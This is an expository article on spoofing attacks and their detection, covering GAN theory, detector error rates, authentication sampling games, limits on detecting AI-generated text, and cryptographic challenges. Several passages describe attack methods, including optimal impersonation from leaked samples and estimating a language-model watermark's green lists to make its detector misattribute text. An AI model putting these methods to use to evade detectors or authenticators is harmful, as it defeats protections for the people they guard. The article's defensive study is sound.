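# Generators against discriminators in security: how generative models make and counter spoofing attacks

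## Spoofing and the game between generator and discriminator

A spoofing attack presents a fake signal to a system so that the system accepts it as coming from a genuine source. The signal may be a radio transmission, a voice, a face or a text. Generative models, which learn the distribution of some data and produce new samples from it, can make these fakes. Researchers also use these models to build and test systems that detect the fakes.

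In a simple case of spoofing, a radio receiver picks up a short burst and has to decide whether its own transmitter sent it. Each transmitter's hardware shifts the phase of the wave by its own amount, and the path through the air shifts and weakens the wave further, so the burst arrives with something like a signature. Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing*, simulated this set-up and trained a neural network at the receiver on 1,000 labelled bursts, each described by 400 measurements. In a test on another 1,000 bursts, 504 from the genuine transmitter and 496 from others, the network rejected 37 of the genuine bursts and accepted 39 of the rest. Those are good results, but the other transmitters sent random signals and did not try to imitate the genuine one. An attacker can do better by recording a genuine transmission and sending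 it again, which is a replay attack, or by training a generative model to produce new signals with the right signature, as Shi and colleagues went on to do.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *spoofing* a little more widely, as deliberately inducing a user or resource to take incorrect action. Its glossary entry includes false satellite-navigation signals that make a receiver miscalculate its position or the time. In each case the defender relies on a detector, a classifier meant to separate genuine input from fake.

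### Two kinds of error

A detector can fail in two ways, and the radio test has examples of both. The spoof acceptance rate is the share of fake signals that the detector accepts as genuine, in this test 39 of 496, or 7.9%. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine signals that it flags as fake, in this test 37 of 504, or 7.3%. (Radio and speech researchers often use "false alarm" the other way round, for an accepted fake. Shi and colleagues do.)

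Most detectors give each signal a score and compare it with a threshold. A stricter threshold lets fewer fakes through but flags more genuine signals, so designers can make either error rate as low as they like by letting the other rise. The equal error rate avoids this problem by reporting the error at the threshold where the two rates are equal. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), by the organisers of a long-running speech competition, defines it this way. For the radio detector, the equal error rate must lie between 7.3% and 7.9%. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine signal, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking.

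A high AUROC means only that some threshold would work. *Towards Universal GAN Image Detection* (2021) reports that the right threshold for detectors of generated images varies widely from one generator to the next, and whoever runs the detector does not know which generator made a given image. The equal error rate treats accepting a spoof and rejecting a genuine speaker as equally serious. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) replaced it as the speech competition's main measure with a weighted cost, which assumes that one signal in twenty is a spoof and that accepting a spoof is ten times as serious as rejecting a genuine speaker. Since genuine signals are then nineteen times as common as spoofs, the cost is 1.9 times the rate of rejecting genuine speakers plus the rate of accepting spoofs.

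When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose the radio detector kept its error rates but only one signal in twenty was a spoof. Among 1,000 signals, it would raise an alarm for about 46 of the 50 fakes and some 70 of the 950 genuine signals.

An average over many attacks can also hide one that always works. For this reason, the international standard for testing biometric sensors against fakes, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), has testers rate each kind of fake separately. In its example, one system catches nine of ten kinds every time and the tenth never, for an average of 90%, while another catches 85% of every kind. The second system is safer despite its lower average, because an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can defeat the first at will. ISO/IEC also warns that error rates measured on one set of fakes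 do not carry over to a different set, and that a more skilled tester may get more fakes through with the same materials. The warning concerns fingerprints and faces, but the reasoning is not specific to them.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker's chance of success depends partly on their access to the target system. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines white-box attacks as those that assume full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, and the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters.

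White-box access helps so much because neural networks are differentiable. The attacker can compute how each small change to a fake would alter the detector's score, then follow the gradient until the fake passes. A black-box attacker has to probe the detector by trial and error, or practise on a surrogate detector that they have trained or borrowed and hope that fakes that pass the surrogate will also pass the real detector.

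Whether an attacker has studied the defence is a separate question from how much access the attacker has, although the literature often conflates the two. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence. If the defender then changes the defence, an adaptive attack must account for the change. NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) notes that "adaptive" conventionally implies full knowledge of the defence, but extends the term to attackers who see only a system's decisions.

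*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests AI agents that browse the web against an attacker who is adaptive but has something close to black-box access. The attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, has no access to its weights or gradients, and may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. This is probably a fair picture of a determined criminal facing a commercial product whose workings are public knowledge.

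Tests against an attacker who ignores the defence are much easier to pass. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls passing them "necessary but not sufficient", because existing attacks suit existing defences and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength.

### The adversarial network

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the idea of training a generator and a discriminator together. They wanted a better way to generate data and had no security application in mind, though they explained the method by comparing it to a contest between counterfeiters and police.

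A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns random noise z into a synthetic sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and returns a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that x came from the genuine data and not from the generator. A single objective sets them against each other:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

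E_data is the average over genuine samples, and E_noise is the average over the noise. V is high when D gives genuine samples values near 1 and generated samples values near 0. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. This is a minimax game, in which the generator minimises the maximum V that the discriminator can achieve.

Training alternates between the two networks. The algorithm draws a batch of genuine samples and a batch of noise and updates the parameters of D by a small step of gradient ascent, then draws fresh noise and updates the parameters of G by a small step of gradient descent. The generator never receives the genuine data directly and learns about them only through the discriminator's gradient. That gradient is weak early in training, when the fakes are so poor that D rejects them with near certainty and log(1 − D(G(z))) hardly changes as G changes. Goodfellow and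 colleagues therefore suggested training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives a much stronger gradient early on and leaves the end point of the game unchanged.

Against a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple form. Let p_data(x) be the probability of x in the genuine data and p_g(x) the probability that the generator produces it. Each x then contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) is greatest where a/y = b/(1 − y), that is, at y = a/(a + b). Hence

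D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

The optimal discriminator compares the generator's density with the genuine source's density at each point, which is why *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) calls it a local density-ratio object. A sample is suspicious if the generator produces it more often than the genuine source does, regardless of how realistic it looks to a person.

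Putting D* back into V gives the score that the generator faces when its opponent plays perfectly:

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, which averages log(p/q) over samples from p and gives a different answer if p and q are swapped. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, (p + q)/2, and averaging the two results. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best generator therefore minimises the divergence by matching the distribution of the genuine data exactly. D*(x) is then 1/2 for every x.

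Suppose, for example, that every signal is either A or B. Genuine signals are A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the generator produces each half the time. Then D*(A) = 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62, and D*(B) = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A detector that accepts any signal with D* above 0.5 accepts every A and flags every B. It has a spoof acceptance rate of 50%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.65.

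The generator lowers V by producing A more often. Once it reaches 80%, D* is 0.5 for both outcomes and V is at its minimum of −log 4, about −1.39. A defender could still flag every B, but that would flag a fifth of the fakes and a fifth of the genuine signals, for an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

| Generator's output (A, B) | D*(A) | D*(B) | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Share of fakes accepted if the detector flags only B |
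|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.051 | 50% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 80% |
| 1, 0 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.075 | 100% |

The last row shows what happens when the generator trains for too long against a fixed discriminator. With D fixed at 0.62 and 0.29, G can lower V most by producing only A. V drops to about −1.59, but the divergence from the genuine data rises above its starting value. An updated discriminator would give B a value of 1, since only the genuine source still produces it. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this kind of collapse and concluded that D must keep pace with G during training.

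Their theorem also assumes ideal conditions. D can be any function, as *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) makes explicit, and the proof of convergence assumes that D reaches its optimum at every step and that training changes the distribution p_g directly, whereas real training changes the weights of a network. According to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), a generator trained against any weaker discriminator minimises only a lower bound on the divergence and may move in the wrong direction, as in the last row of the table. In *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Franci and Grammatico (2020) prove that a modified training algorithm converges if the game is monotone, which means roughly that gradient steps from two different starting points do not move the points further apart, but they say that GANs rarely meet this condition.

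### Why the discriminator is not yet a defence

Training a GAN also produces a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish genuine samples from fakes, which could be deployed as a detector. Shi and colleagues describe their radio GAN as producing both a spoofing mechanism for the attacker and a trained defence for the defender. The theory gives some reason to doubt the defence. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator returns one half for every input, which is no better than guessing. If it can still distinguish genuine samples from fakes, training has stopped short of the equilibrium, and the discriminator has learned only the difference between genuine data and the output of one particular generator.

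Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, attribute the problem to a difference in purpose. Adversarial learning in security subjects a classifier to the strongest possible attack to make it robust, whereas a GAN uses its discriminator to produce the best possible generator. The discriminator was not designed to work without the generator.

The example already shows how badly a detector can do against a generator it was not trained against. If a different attacker sends A every time, the detector trained on the even mixture of A and B accepts every fake, and its AUROC falls to 0.4, which is worse than chance. The new generator succeeds even though it is a poorer imitation by Jensen-Shannon divergence, because its fakes lie in a region the detector never learned to flag.

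A deployed detector is routinely in this position because it faces generators it did not train with. Work on image detectors found the effect early. *Towards Universal GAN Image Detection* reports that a detector rarely fails on the types of image it saw in training, but *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?* (2021) found that a mismatch between training and test data seriously impaired the detectors of the time, as did ordinary compression and resizing. A deployed detector also stays the same until its owner retrains it, whereas the discriminator inside a GAN can adapt to every improvement in the generator.

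Generators and discriminators are now seldom trained together. Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which turn noise into a sample by removing the noise in small steps and need no discriminator, so the game today is often between systems that different people built separately. The attacks that Wang and colleagues assembled for their speech competition came from both GAN-based and diffusion-based systems. The entrants had to detect them without having trained the generators, and no attack in the training data reappeared in the final test.

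### Three uses in security

Security researchers mainly take from the GAN the practice of setting a generative model and a classifier against each other. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) describes the technology as a case of the dual-use dilemma, since attackers can use it just as much as defenders can. Both attackers and defenders have found uses for this practice.

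An attacker can train a generator against a surrogate detector. In the radio experiment, the attackers place their own receiver close to the target and use it as the discriminator, assuming that whatever fools their receiver will also fool the target's. After training, they need only the generator. The attack works better the more closely the surrogate resembles the real detector, so publishing a detector can help attackers. *Detecting GAN-generated Imagery using Color Cues* (2018) raised this concern about detectors based on deep networks, because an attacker could build any differentiable detector into the discriminator of a GAN and train the generator further until it learned a countermeasure.

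A defender can run the same procedure and keep the discriminator as a detector. The generator supplies labelled fakes for the detector to train on, possibly including kinds that no attacker has yet used. The defender has no reason to train to equilibrium, where the detector would be useless, and can use many generators instead of one. NIST counts a closely related method, adversarial training, among the most promising protections against manipulated inputs. In adversarial training, the defender repeatedly generates such inputs and adds them, correctly labelled, to the training data. The difficulty, as ISO/IEC describes for fingerprints, is that the detector is trained only on fakes that the defender thought of generating, and an attacker may think of others.

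A defender can also use a generative model to clean an input before classifying it, which is called purification. PixelDefend, one of the defences that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines, tries to remove an attacker's changes by replacing the incoming image with a nearby one that has a higher probability under its generative model. This method is meant for small malicious changes to a genuine input. A fake that a good generator has made from scratch may already have a high probability under the model, in which case purification would change it little.

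## What the mathematics says about who can win

Goodfellow and colleagues proved their theorem for a generator that can learn the genuine distribution perfectly. Real attackers often have too little data for that. An impersonator may have only one photograph of the target, or a few seconds of speech. In simplified settings, researchers have worked out exactly how much this shortage helps the defender, and what limits a detector faces when the attacker has enough data.

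### A game with a limited number of samples

*Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks* (Mor, Peterfreund and colleagues, 2020) describes a game built around the number of samples each side holds. The game picks a person at random from a known population. The defender's detector, called the authenticator, has k registered samples of that person, such as photographs taken when the person opened an account. The attacker has m other samples that have leaked. Anyone logging in as that person must show n samples, and the authenticator decides whether they come from the person or from an attacker. Half of all logins are attacks, and the score is the share of correct decisions.

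Neither side sees the other's samples, but both know the population and how one person's samples vary. The authenticator commits to a decision rule first, and an adaptive attacker then picks the best attack against it. The attacker may use any method and has unlimited computing power.

Mor and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Let f(x|a) be the probability that the real person presents the set of samples x at login, given the registered samples a, and let g(x|a) be the probability that the attacker does. The best authenticator accepts x if f(x|a) is greater than g(x|a). This is the comparison that a GAN's optimal discriminator makes, applied to a whole set of samples at once. The best attacker makes g as close as possible to f, on average over the registered samples.

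"Close" here means having a small total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities for each outcome. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same outcome. At equilibrium, the authenticator's accuracy is (1 + TV)/2.

At equilibrium in a GAN, the discriminator does no better than chance. Here the authenticator can do better than chance, because an attacker with too few samples cannot make g equal to f. The authenticator needs to keep only the registered samples secret. It can publish its rule without losing any advantage, because the analysis already assumes that the attacker knows the rule when choosing an attack.

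### When replay is enough

If n is at most m, the attacker needs no generative model and can show n of the leaked samples. These are real samples of the right person that the authenticator has never seen, so given the registered samples, they have the same distribution as a fresh set. Then f and g are equal, TV is 0, and the best possible accuracy for any authenticator is 0.5.

A login that asks for one photograph therefore fails as soon as one other photograph has leaked, and public figures have thousands online. The proof assumes that any genuine sample is acceptable at login, so it doesn't cover an authenticator that can ask for something specific or tell an old sample from a new one.

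### The Gaussian case

An attacker with fewer than n leaked samples has to invent something. Mor and colleagues solve this case exactly for Gaussian data. Each sample is a list of d numbers that vary in a known way around the person's average, which is unknown and could lie anywhere. The best authenticator compares the mean of the n samples shown at login with the mean of the k registered samples, and accepts if the distance is below a threshold.

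An obvious attack is to draw n new samples around the mean of the leaked ones. Their mean will miss the leaked mean slightly, by chance, and this adds a second error to the one that the leaked mean already contains. The best attack removes the second error. The attacker draws n noise vectors W₁, …, Wₙ, subtracts their average and adds the leaked mean:

Xᵢ = Wᵢ − mean(W) + mean(Y)

Here Y is the leaked set. The fakes scatter as naturally as genuine samples do, and their mean equals the leaked mean exactly.

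Suppose that one sample has leaked, the login requires five samples and the authenticator has five registered (m = 1, n = 5, k = 5). In units where a single sample has a variance of 1 in every coordinate, the average of five samples has a variance of 1/5. For a genuine user, the difference between the login mean and the registered mean therefore has a variance of 1/n + 1/k = 0.4. The attacker's login mean is the single leaked sample, so the variance is 1/m + 1/k = 1.2, three times as large. The authenticator has to infer from one observed distance which of the two variances applies.

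The two explanations are equally likely at a squared distance of about 0.66d, so the best rule accepts anything below that. In two dimensions the threshold is 1.32, and the probability that the squared distance exceeds a value t is exp(−t/2v), where v is the variance. The false-alarm rate is therefore exp(−1.32/0.8), or 19%, and the authenticator catches exp(−1.32/2.4), or 58%, of the attacks. Its accuracy is about 69%, the average of the 81% of genuine inputs it accepts and the 58% of attacks it catches.

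In ten dimensions, the false-alarm rate falls to 9% and the spoof acceptance rate to 14%, and accuracy rises to 88%. Against the obvious attack, the best authenticator would reach 91% accuracy.

The same formula gives the best accuracy for other numbers of samples:

| Leaked (m) | Registered (k) | Shown at login (n) | Variance ratio | Accuracy, 2 dimensions | Accuracy, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
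| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.00 | 69% | 88% |
| 1 | 5 | unlimited | 6.00 | 79% | 97% |
| 1 | unlimited | 5 | 5.00 | 77% | 96% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.25 | 54% | 60% |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.13 | 52% | 55% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |

The defender's advantage is almost gone once four samples have leaked, one fewer than a replay attack needs. Asking for more samples at login helps only up to a point, because with five registered samples the authenticator has only a rough estimate of the person's average. In the fourth row, the attacker holds twice as many samples as the authenticator has registered, yet the authenticator still does slightly better than guessing. This surprised Mor and colleagues, but it happens because the attacker has to produce five samples from only two.

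Accuracy rises with the number of dimensions because each coordinate gives another reading of the same variance. Mor and colleagues call this very encouraging for faces, video and voice, which have many dimensions. That may be premature, because in the Gaussian game each extra dimension adds a number about the person that the attacker can estimate only from the leaked samples. Training on millions of other faces already gives a generator a good deal of information about what a new face can look like, so a photograph with thousands of pixels may behave like a game with far fewer dimensions.

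### The game with real faces

For data where no formula gives the solution, Mor and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other, as in a GAN. Their attacker network follows the Gaussian solution. It encodes the leaked images, draws noise vectors, shifts them so that their mean matches that of the encoded images, and decodes each into an image. On Gaussian data, the trained networks came very close to the theoretical accuracy.

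They then used VoxCeleb2, a collection of face videos, training on 5,994 people and testing on 118 others. As in the worked example, there was one leaked image, and registration and login used five images each. For comparison they ran ArcFace, then a leading system for checking whether two photographs show the same person. The scores are accuracies, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Attack | Game-trained authenticator | ArcFace |
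|---|---|---|
| Five real images of a random other person | 0.897 | 0.998 |
| Replay of the one leaked image, five times | 0.837 | 0.598 |
| Five images from the trained attacker network | 0.822 | 0.526 |

ArcFace is nearly perfect at the task it was built for but little better than chance against the generator. Game training raised the worst score from 0.526 to 0.822, but it also raised the error on ordinary impostors from 0.2% to 10.3%. A bank that meets a hundred ordinary impostors for every generated face would probably prefer ArcFace or run both systems.

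A simple check for identical images would catch an attacker who shows the same picture five times, which makes the replay row less impressive. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the game-trained authenticator scored 0.942 against replay and 0.868 against the trained attacker. The comparison system scored 0.509 and 0.785, so replay was the more dangerous attack against it.

The theorem guarantees the authenticator's accuracy against every possible attacker, but only at the equilibrium, and nothing shows that the face networks reached it. The 0.822 comes from a test against the generator that had trained alongside this authenticator. A new generator trained against the finished authenticator might fool it more often. The images were also only 64 by 64 pixels, and the theory assumes independent samples, but frames from a video of someone talking are not independent.

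### A ceiling for every detector

The sampling game gives the defender an advantage when the attacker is short of data. A company that trains a language model on much of the internet is not short of human text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, asked how well any detector could do against such a generator, and proved that

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

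where TV is the total variation distance between the genuine and the generated distribution. The proof is short. TV is also the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. The signals that a detector flags form such a set. At every threshold, therefore, the share of fakes it flags is at most the false-alarm rate plus TV, and of course at most 1. The AUROC is the area under the curve of the first rate against the second. Under the highest curve allowed, the sloping part has an area of (1 − TV²)/2 and the flat part an area of TV, and their sum is the bound.

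At a TV of 0.2, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.68. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. For a school to catch 90% of generated essays while accusing no more than 1% of honest students, the TV must be at least 0.89, which means the distributions of generated and student-written essays must hardly overlap.

Sadasivan and colleagues point out that if a model closely imitates the writing of one group of people, a detector must either flag that group's own writing often or let the model's output through.

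The theorem holds for any two distributions, whether of text, voices or radio bursts. How much it matters in practice depends on how small TV is, which is much less certain. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they generated artificial three-token sequences from known probabilities, trained small neural networks to imitate them and computed the distance exactly. The distance fell as the networks grew. In the second, they compared human web text with the output of GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. Real text has too many possible sequences to count, so they sorted all tokens (words or pieces of words) into five groups and compared how often each sequence of groups occurred. The distance again fell from the smallest model to the largest.

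Merging tokens into groups can hide differences between two distributions but not create them. The second experiment therefore estimates a lower bound on the true distance, which could stay large while the estimate falls. The trend is plausible, but the experiments don't show that TV for real text is close to the values at which detection becomes hopeless.

### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but dispute the pessimistic conclusion drawn from it. Someone investigating a suspicious social media account can usually read hundreds of its posts. If all the posts come from the same source, the relevant distance is between two distributions over collections of posts, and it grows with the size of the collection. For independent samples, it approaches 1 exponentially fast unless the two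 sources are identical.

A coin example illustrates both claims. Suppose a genuine source tosses a fair coin, while a fake source tosses one that lands heads 60% of the time. For one toss, the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is 0.1, and the upper bound on the AUROC is 0.595. For a hundred tosses, the TV is about 0.69 and the bound is 0.95.

| Tosses | TV | Bound on AUROC | Best AUROC actually possible |
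|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.595 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

A detector that flags 56 or more heads in a hundred tosses wrongly flags 14% of genuine samples and accepts 18% of spoofs.

The values in the last column are lower than the bound, although Chakraborty and colleagues write that a likelihood-ratio detector, which compares how probable the sample is under each source, always attains it. This detector does achieve the smallest possible sum of the two error rates, but at a single threshold, and the AUROC depends on all thresholds. For every genuine distribution, Sadasivan and colleagues construct a fake one for which a detector does reach the bound, but the two distributions in the coin example are not such a pair.

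The number of samples a detector needs grows quickly as the fakes improve. If δ is the TV for a single sample and ε the AUROC that the defender wants, Chakraborty and colleagues put the number at the order of

(1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the required number. In the coin example, 1/δ² is 100, and detection does become useful at about a hundred tosses. Detecting a fake coin with a 51% chance of heads would take about a hundred times as many.

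They also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopaedia paragraphs. With two independent passages instead of one, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Existing detectors not trained for these data improved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 as the texts grew longer. Automatic paraphrasing of the generated text lowered detection by about 15%, but detection still improved with longer texts.

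They also estimated the AUROC of the best possible detector from the frequencies of short word sequences. The estimate rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. Part of the rise may come from the small sample. Most six-word sequences occur only once in a few hundred passages, so two samples from the same writer would also look very different.

The dispute is mostly about whether the samples are independent. In a later version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues reply that sentences in one document depend on each other, that a teacher cannot ask for several essays on every assignment, and that a person may edit what a bot posts. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues covers dependent samples. It divides a text into independent groups, such as topics, with a set strength of dependence within each group. Larger groups and stronger dependence increase the number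 of samples needed. Detection remains possible in principle, but someone with a single essay cannot collect more data.

An adaptive attacker makes the assumption even more doubtful. The exponential improvement applies to a fake source that produces each sample independently and repeats the same small mistake each time. An attacker who knows that the defender will pool the samples can plan them together. The owner of the biased coin could count the heads and turn over a few coins so that every hundred tosses contain a believable number of heads. The best attacker in the Gaussian game similarly forces the mean of all five fakes to the right value, and does better than an attacker who draws them independently.

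The detector also has to know both distributions to compute a likelihood ratio. The authenticator in the sampling game has to infer the person's average from k samples, so its accuracy levels off in the table even with unlimited samples at login. The case for pooling is therefore strongest where the defender knows the genuine source well and the attacker runs a generator without watching the totals. Many spam accounts probably fit that description, unlike a careful impersonator of one person.

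### When the attacker may change only so much

In the games so far, the attacker can present anything, but some attackers have less freedom. A spammer has to keep the sales message in the email, and someone hiding which camera took a photograph still wants it to show the same scene. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) studies attackers of this kind. The attacker starts with a sequence of n symbols from the wrong source and may alter it only up to a fixed average distortion per symbol. The defender has a training sequence of N symbols from the genuine source and must decide whether the test sequence came from the same source. The false-alarm rate must shrink at least as fast as 2^(−λn), where the designer chooses λ.

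In this game the defender has a strictly dominant strategy, that is, one that is best whatever the attacker does. It uses only the frequency of each symbol. Let P_test and P_train be the frequencies in the test and training sequences, and P_pool those in the two sequences joined together. The defender computes

h = KL(P_test, P_pool) + (N/n) · KL(P_train, P_pool)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The value of h is small if one common source could easily have produced both sequences. The defender accepts the test sequence if h is below λ, minus a correction that vanishes for long sequences.

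This rule is dominant because of the false-alarm limit. If h is below the threshold, some genuine source would produce such a pair of sequences too often for the defender to flag it without breaking the limit. If h is above the threshold, every possible genuine source produces the pair so rarely that the defender can flag it. There are few enough different frequency tables that flagging all such pairs still stays within the limit. The rule therefore flags everything the limit allows, and any other permitted rule flags less. This reasoning holds whatever the attacker does, so the defender doesn't need to guess the attack or respond to new ones. The attacker's best reply is to make h as small as the distortion limit allows.

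A defender with a dominant strategy can still lose. If an attacker's coin lands heads 60% of the time and the attacker may change one toss in ten, they can match the frequencies of a fair coin by turning ten heads in every hundred into tails. If they may change only one toss in twenty-five, at least 56% of the tosses remain heads, and the defender can detect the coin from a long enough sequence, provided that the false-alarm limit allows flagging 56% heads. Barni and Tondi call the set of fake sources that the attacker can disguise in this way the indistinguishability region. For sources inside it, the defender cannot make the spoof acceptance rate shrink exponentially as the sequences get longer.

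The region is larger when the defender knows the genuine source only from training data than when they know it exactly. Its size is the same whether the attacker has the defender's training sequence or a separate one from the same source. Hiding the training data therefore doesn't help the defender in this setting, because over long sequences the attacker can learn the source equally well from their own data.

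The proof requires a defender who looks only at symbol frequencies. Barni and Tondi explicitly impose this restriction because an attacker's changes could leave patterns in the order of the symbols that a more thorough defender might find. The results also concern the limit of very long sequences and assume that the attacker never tampers with genuine signals to cause false alarms.

A distortion limit is harder to justify for generated fakes. Mor and colleagues reject it for impersonation, arguing that with good generative models the only realistic restriction on an attacker is how much information the attacker has. This seems right for a cloned voice or an invented face, because there is no original signal that the fake has to resemble. The distortion-limited game is a much better fit for defences such as purification, which counter small changes to an existing signal.

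### Information the attacker lacks

If the attacker may present anything, the defender's advantage has to come from information the attacker doesn't have. In the sampling game, the attacker lacks information about the person's average, and the defender can exploit this by asking for more samples than have leaked. But leaks accumulate over the years, users don't become more patient with logins, and nobody can replace a leaked face as they would a password.

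A system can also exploit what the attacker lacks by issuing a fresh challenge, such as asking the caller to read out a random six-digit number. The replay theorem then no longer applies, because it requires leaked samples to be as good as new ones, and an old recording was made for an earlier challenge. An attacker with whole recordings of a hundred different numbers would have the right one about once in 10,000 attempts. A voice generator that can imitate the person can read out any number, so the contest again depends on the statistics of the voice, although the attacker now has to produce the fake within seconds.

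*On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists challenge-response and freshness checks among the measures that make radio forgery harder. To forge a transmitter's hardware signature, or fingerprint, an attacker needs only a signal that the receiver accepts, not a rebuilt transmitter. They must estimate the fingerprint, create a matching waveform and send it through their own imperfect hardware, and the signal must then survive the channel and the receiver's processing. Errors at each stage can distort or amplify those from the stage before. But the receiver has to tolerate some variation in genuine signals, so a forgery does not have to match the fingerprint exactly.

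Zhang and colleagues therefore define success as hitting this target repeatedly, across many packets and changing conditions. If a forger hit it 90% of the time and the misses were independent, requiring ten hits in a row would stop about 65% of attempts. But a forger with well-adjusted equipment might hit ten times as easily as once, so this calculation, like the one for social media posts, depends on independence. The paper offers a framework for a theory but no bound on a forger's success. Zhang and colleagues write that the field still lacks a fundamental theory of why such fingerprints can serve as reliable identities, and that high accuracy in tests may come from features of the location or the receiver.

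A secret cryptographic key gives the defender a much larger advantage. Suppose a transmitter and a receiver share a random key. The receiver sends a fresh random challenge, and the transmitter answers with a 128-bit tag, which it computes from the key and the challenge using a public function. The receiver does the same computation and accepts only an identical tag.

To anyone without the key, a genuine tag looks like 128 coin tosses. An attacker can easily generate random strings that look the same, and a detector without the key could do no better than guess between them, because the two distributions are practically identical to it. A receiver who knows the key and the challenge can compute the one genuine tag, which a random guess matches with probability 2^(−128), or about 3 in 10^39. For this receiver TV is almost exactly 1, so the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues allows a nearly perfect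 detector. The theorem applies to the distributions as they appear to someone with the detector's information.

In terms of the sampling game, the key is a registered sample that fixes the correct answer completely, and the attacker's leaked samples are of no practical use in finding it. But someone who could try every possible key could usually identify the right one from a handful of old challenges and tags. The game of Mor and colleagues allows an attacker with unlimited computing power, and that attacker would win. A key protects the defender only as long as the attacker has no efficient method of using the leaked tags.

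Sadasivan and colleagues rely on the same distinction between what exists in principle and what a computer can find. Language models choose their words with pseudorandom numbers, which a program computes from a starting value called the seed. Other researchers had objected that such a model can produce only a tiny set of possible texts, which a person would almost never write by chance, so TV is close to 1 and the bound imposes no limit. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that TV is close to 1, but prove that a detector with realistic computing power gains only a negligible amount from this, because it cannot recognise the set without the seed. With the seed, it could predict the model's output. Keeping the seed secret therefore protects the evader, unlike the secret used in an authentication tag, which protects the defender.

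A secret helps a detector only if attackers can't work it out from the outputs they see. One watermarking scheme for language models uses a private pseudorandom generator to pick a "green list" of favoured words after each word, and its detector counts how many words in a text come from these lists. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times, recorded which words tended to follow each of 181 common words, and so estimated the lists without access to the generator. People could then use the estimates to write texts that the detector attributed to the model, which lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.998 to 0.013. Cryptographers, by contrast, design authentication tags so that an attacker who has seen a million of them still cannot forge another.

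A key also proves less than a face or a voice is supposed to. It shows that the sender had the key, but the key may be on a stolen phone. A phone will also compute a valid tag for a call when a loudspeaker is playing a cloned voice into its microphone. Many of the people a detector has to judge, such as an unknown caller or the author of an essay, share no key with the defender, and for them the statistical limits apply in full.

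## Experiments in which generated spoofs train the defence

A detector that shares no secret with the people it checks has to learn what fakes look like, and a generator can supply the examples. The simplest method is to add the generator's output to an ordinary training set, which requires only a working generator and correct labels. Training the generator and detector together, as in a GAN, takes more computing power, requires a way to pass the detector's scores back to the generator, and can become unstable. A defender who has no spoofs can train a GAN on genuine data and keep its discriminator as the detector.

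All of these methods can fail in similar ways. If the generator makes only one kind of fake, the detector may miss other kinds. Generated samples can contain a trace that real spoofs lack, and a detector that learns to rely on it will do well in training but badly in use. Training on hard fakes can also reduce accuracy on ordinary input, as it did for the game-trained face authenticator. This often means more false alarms.

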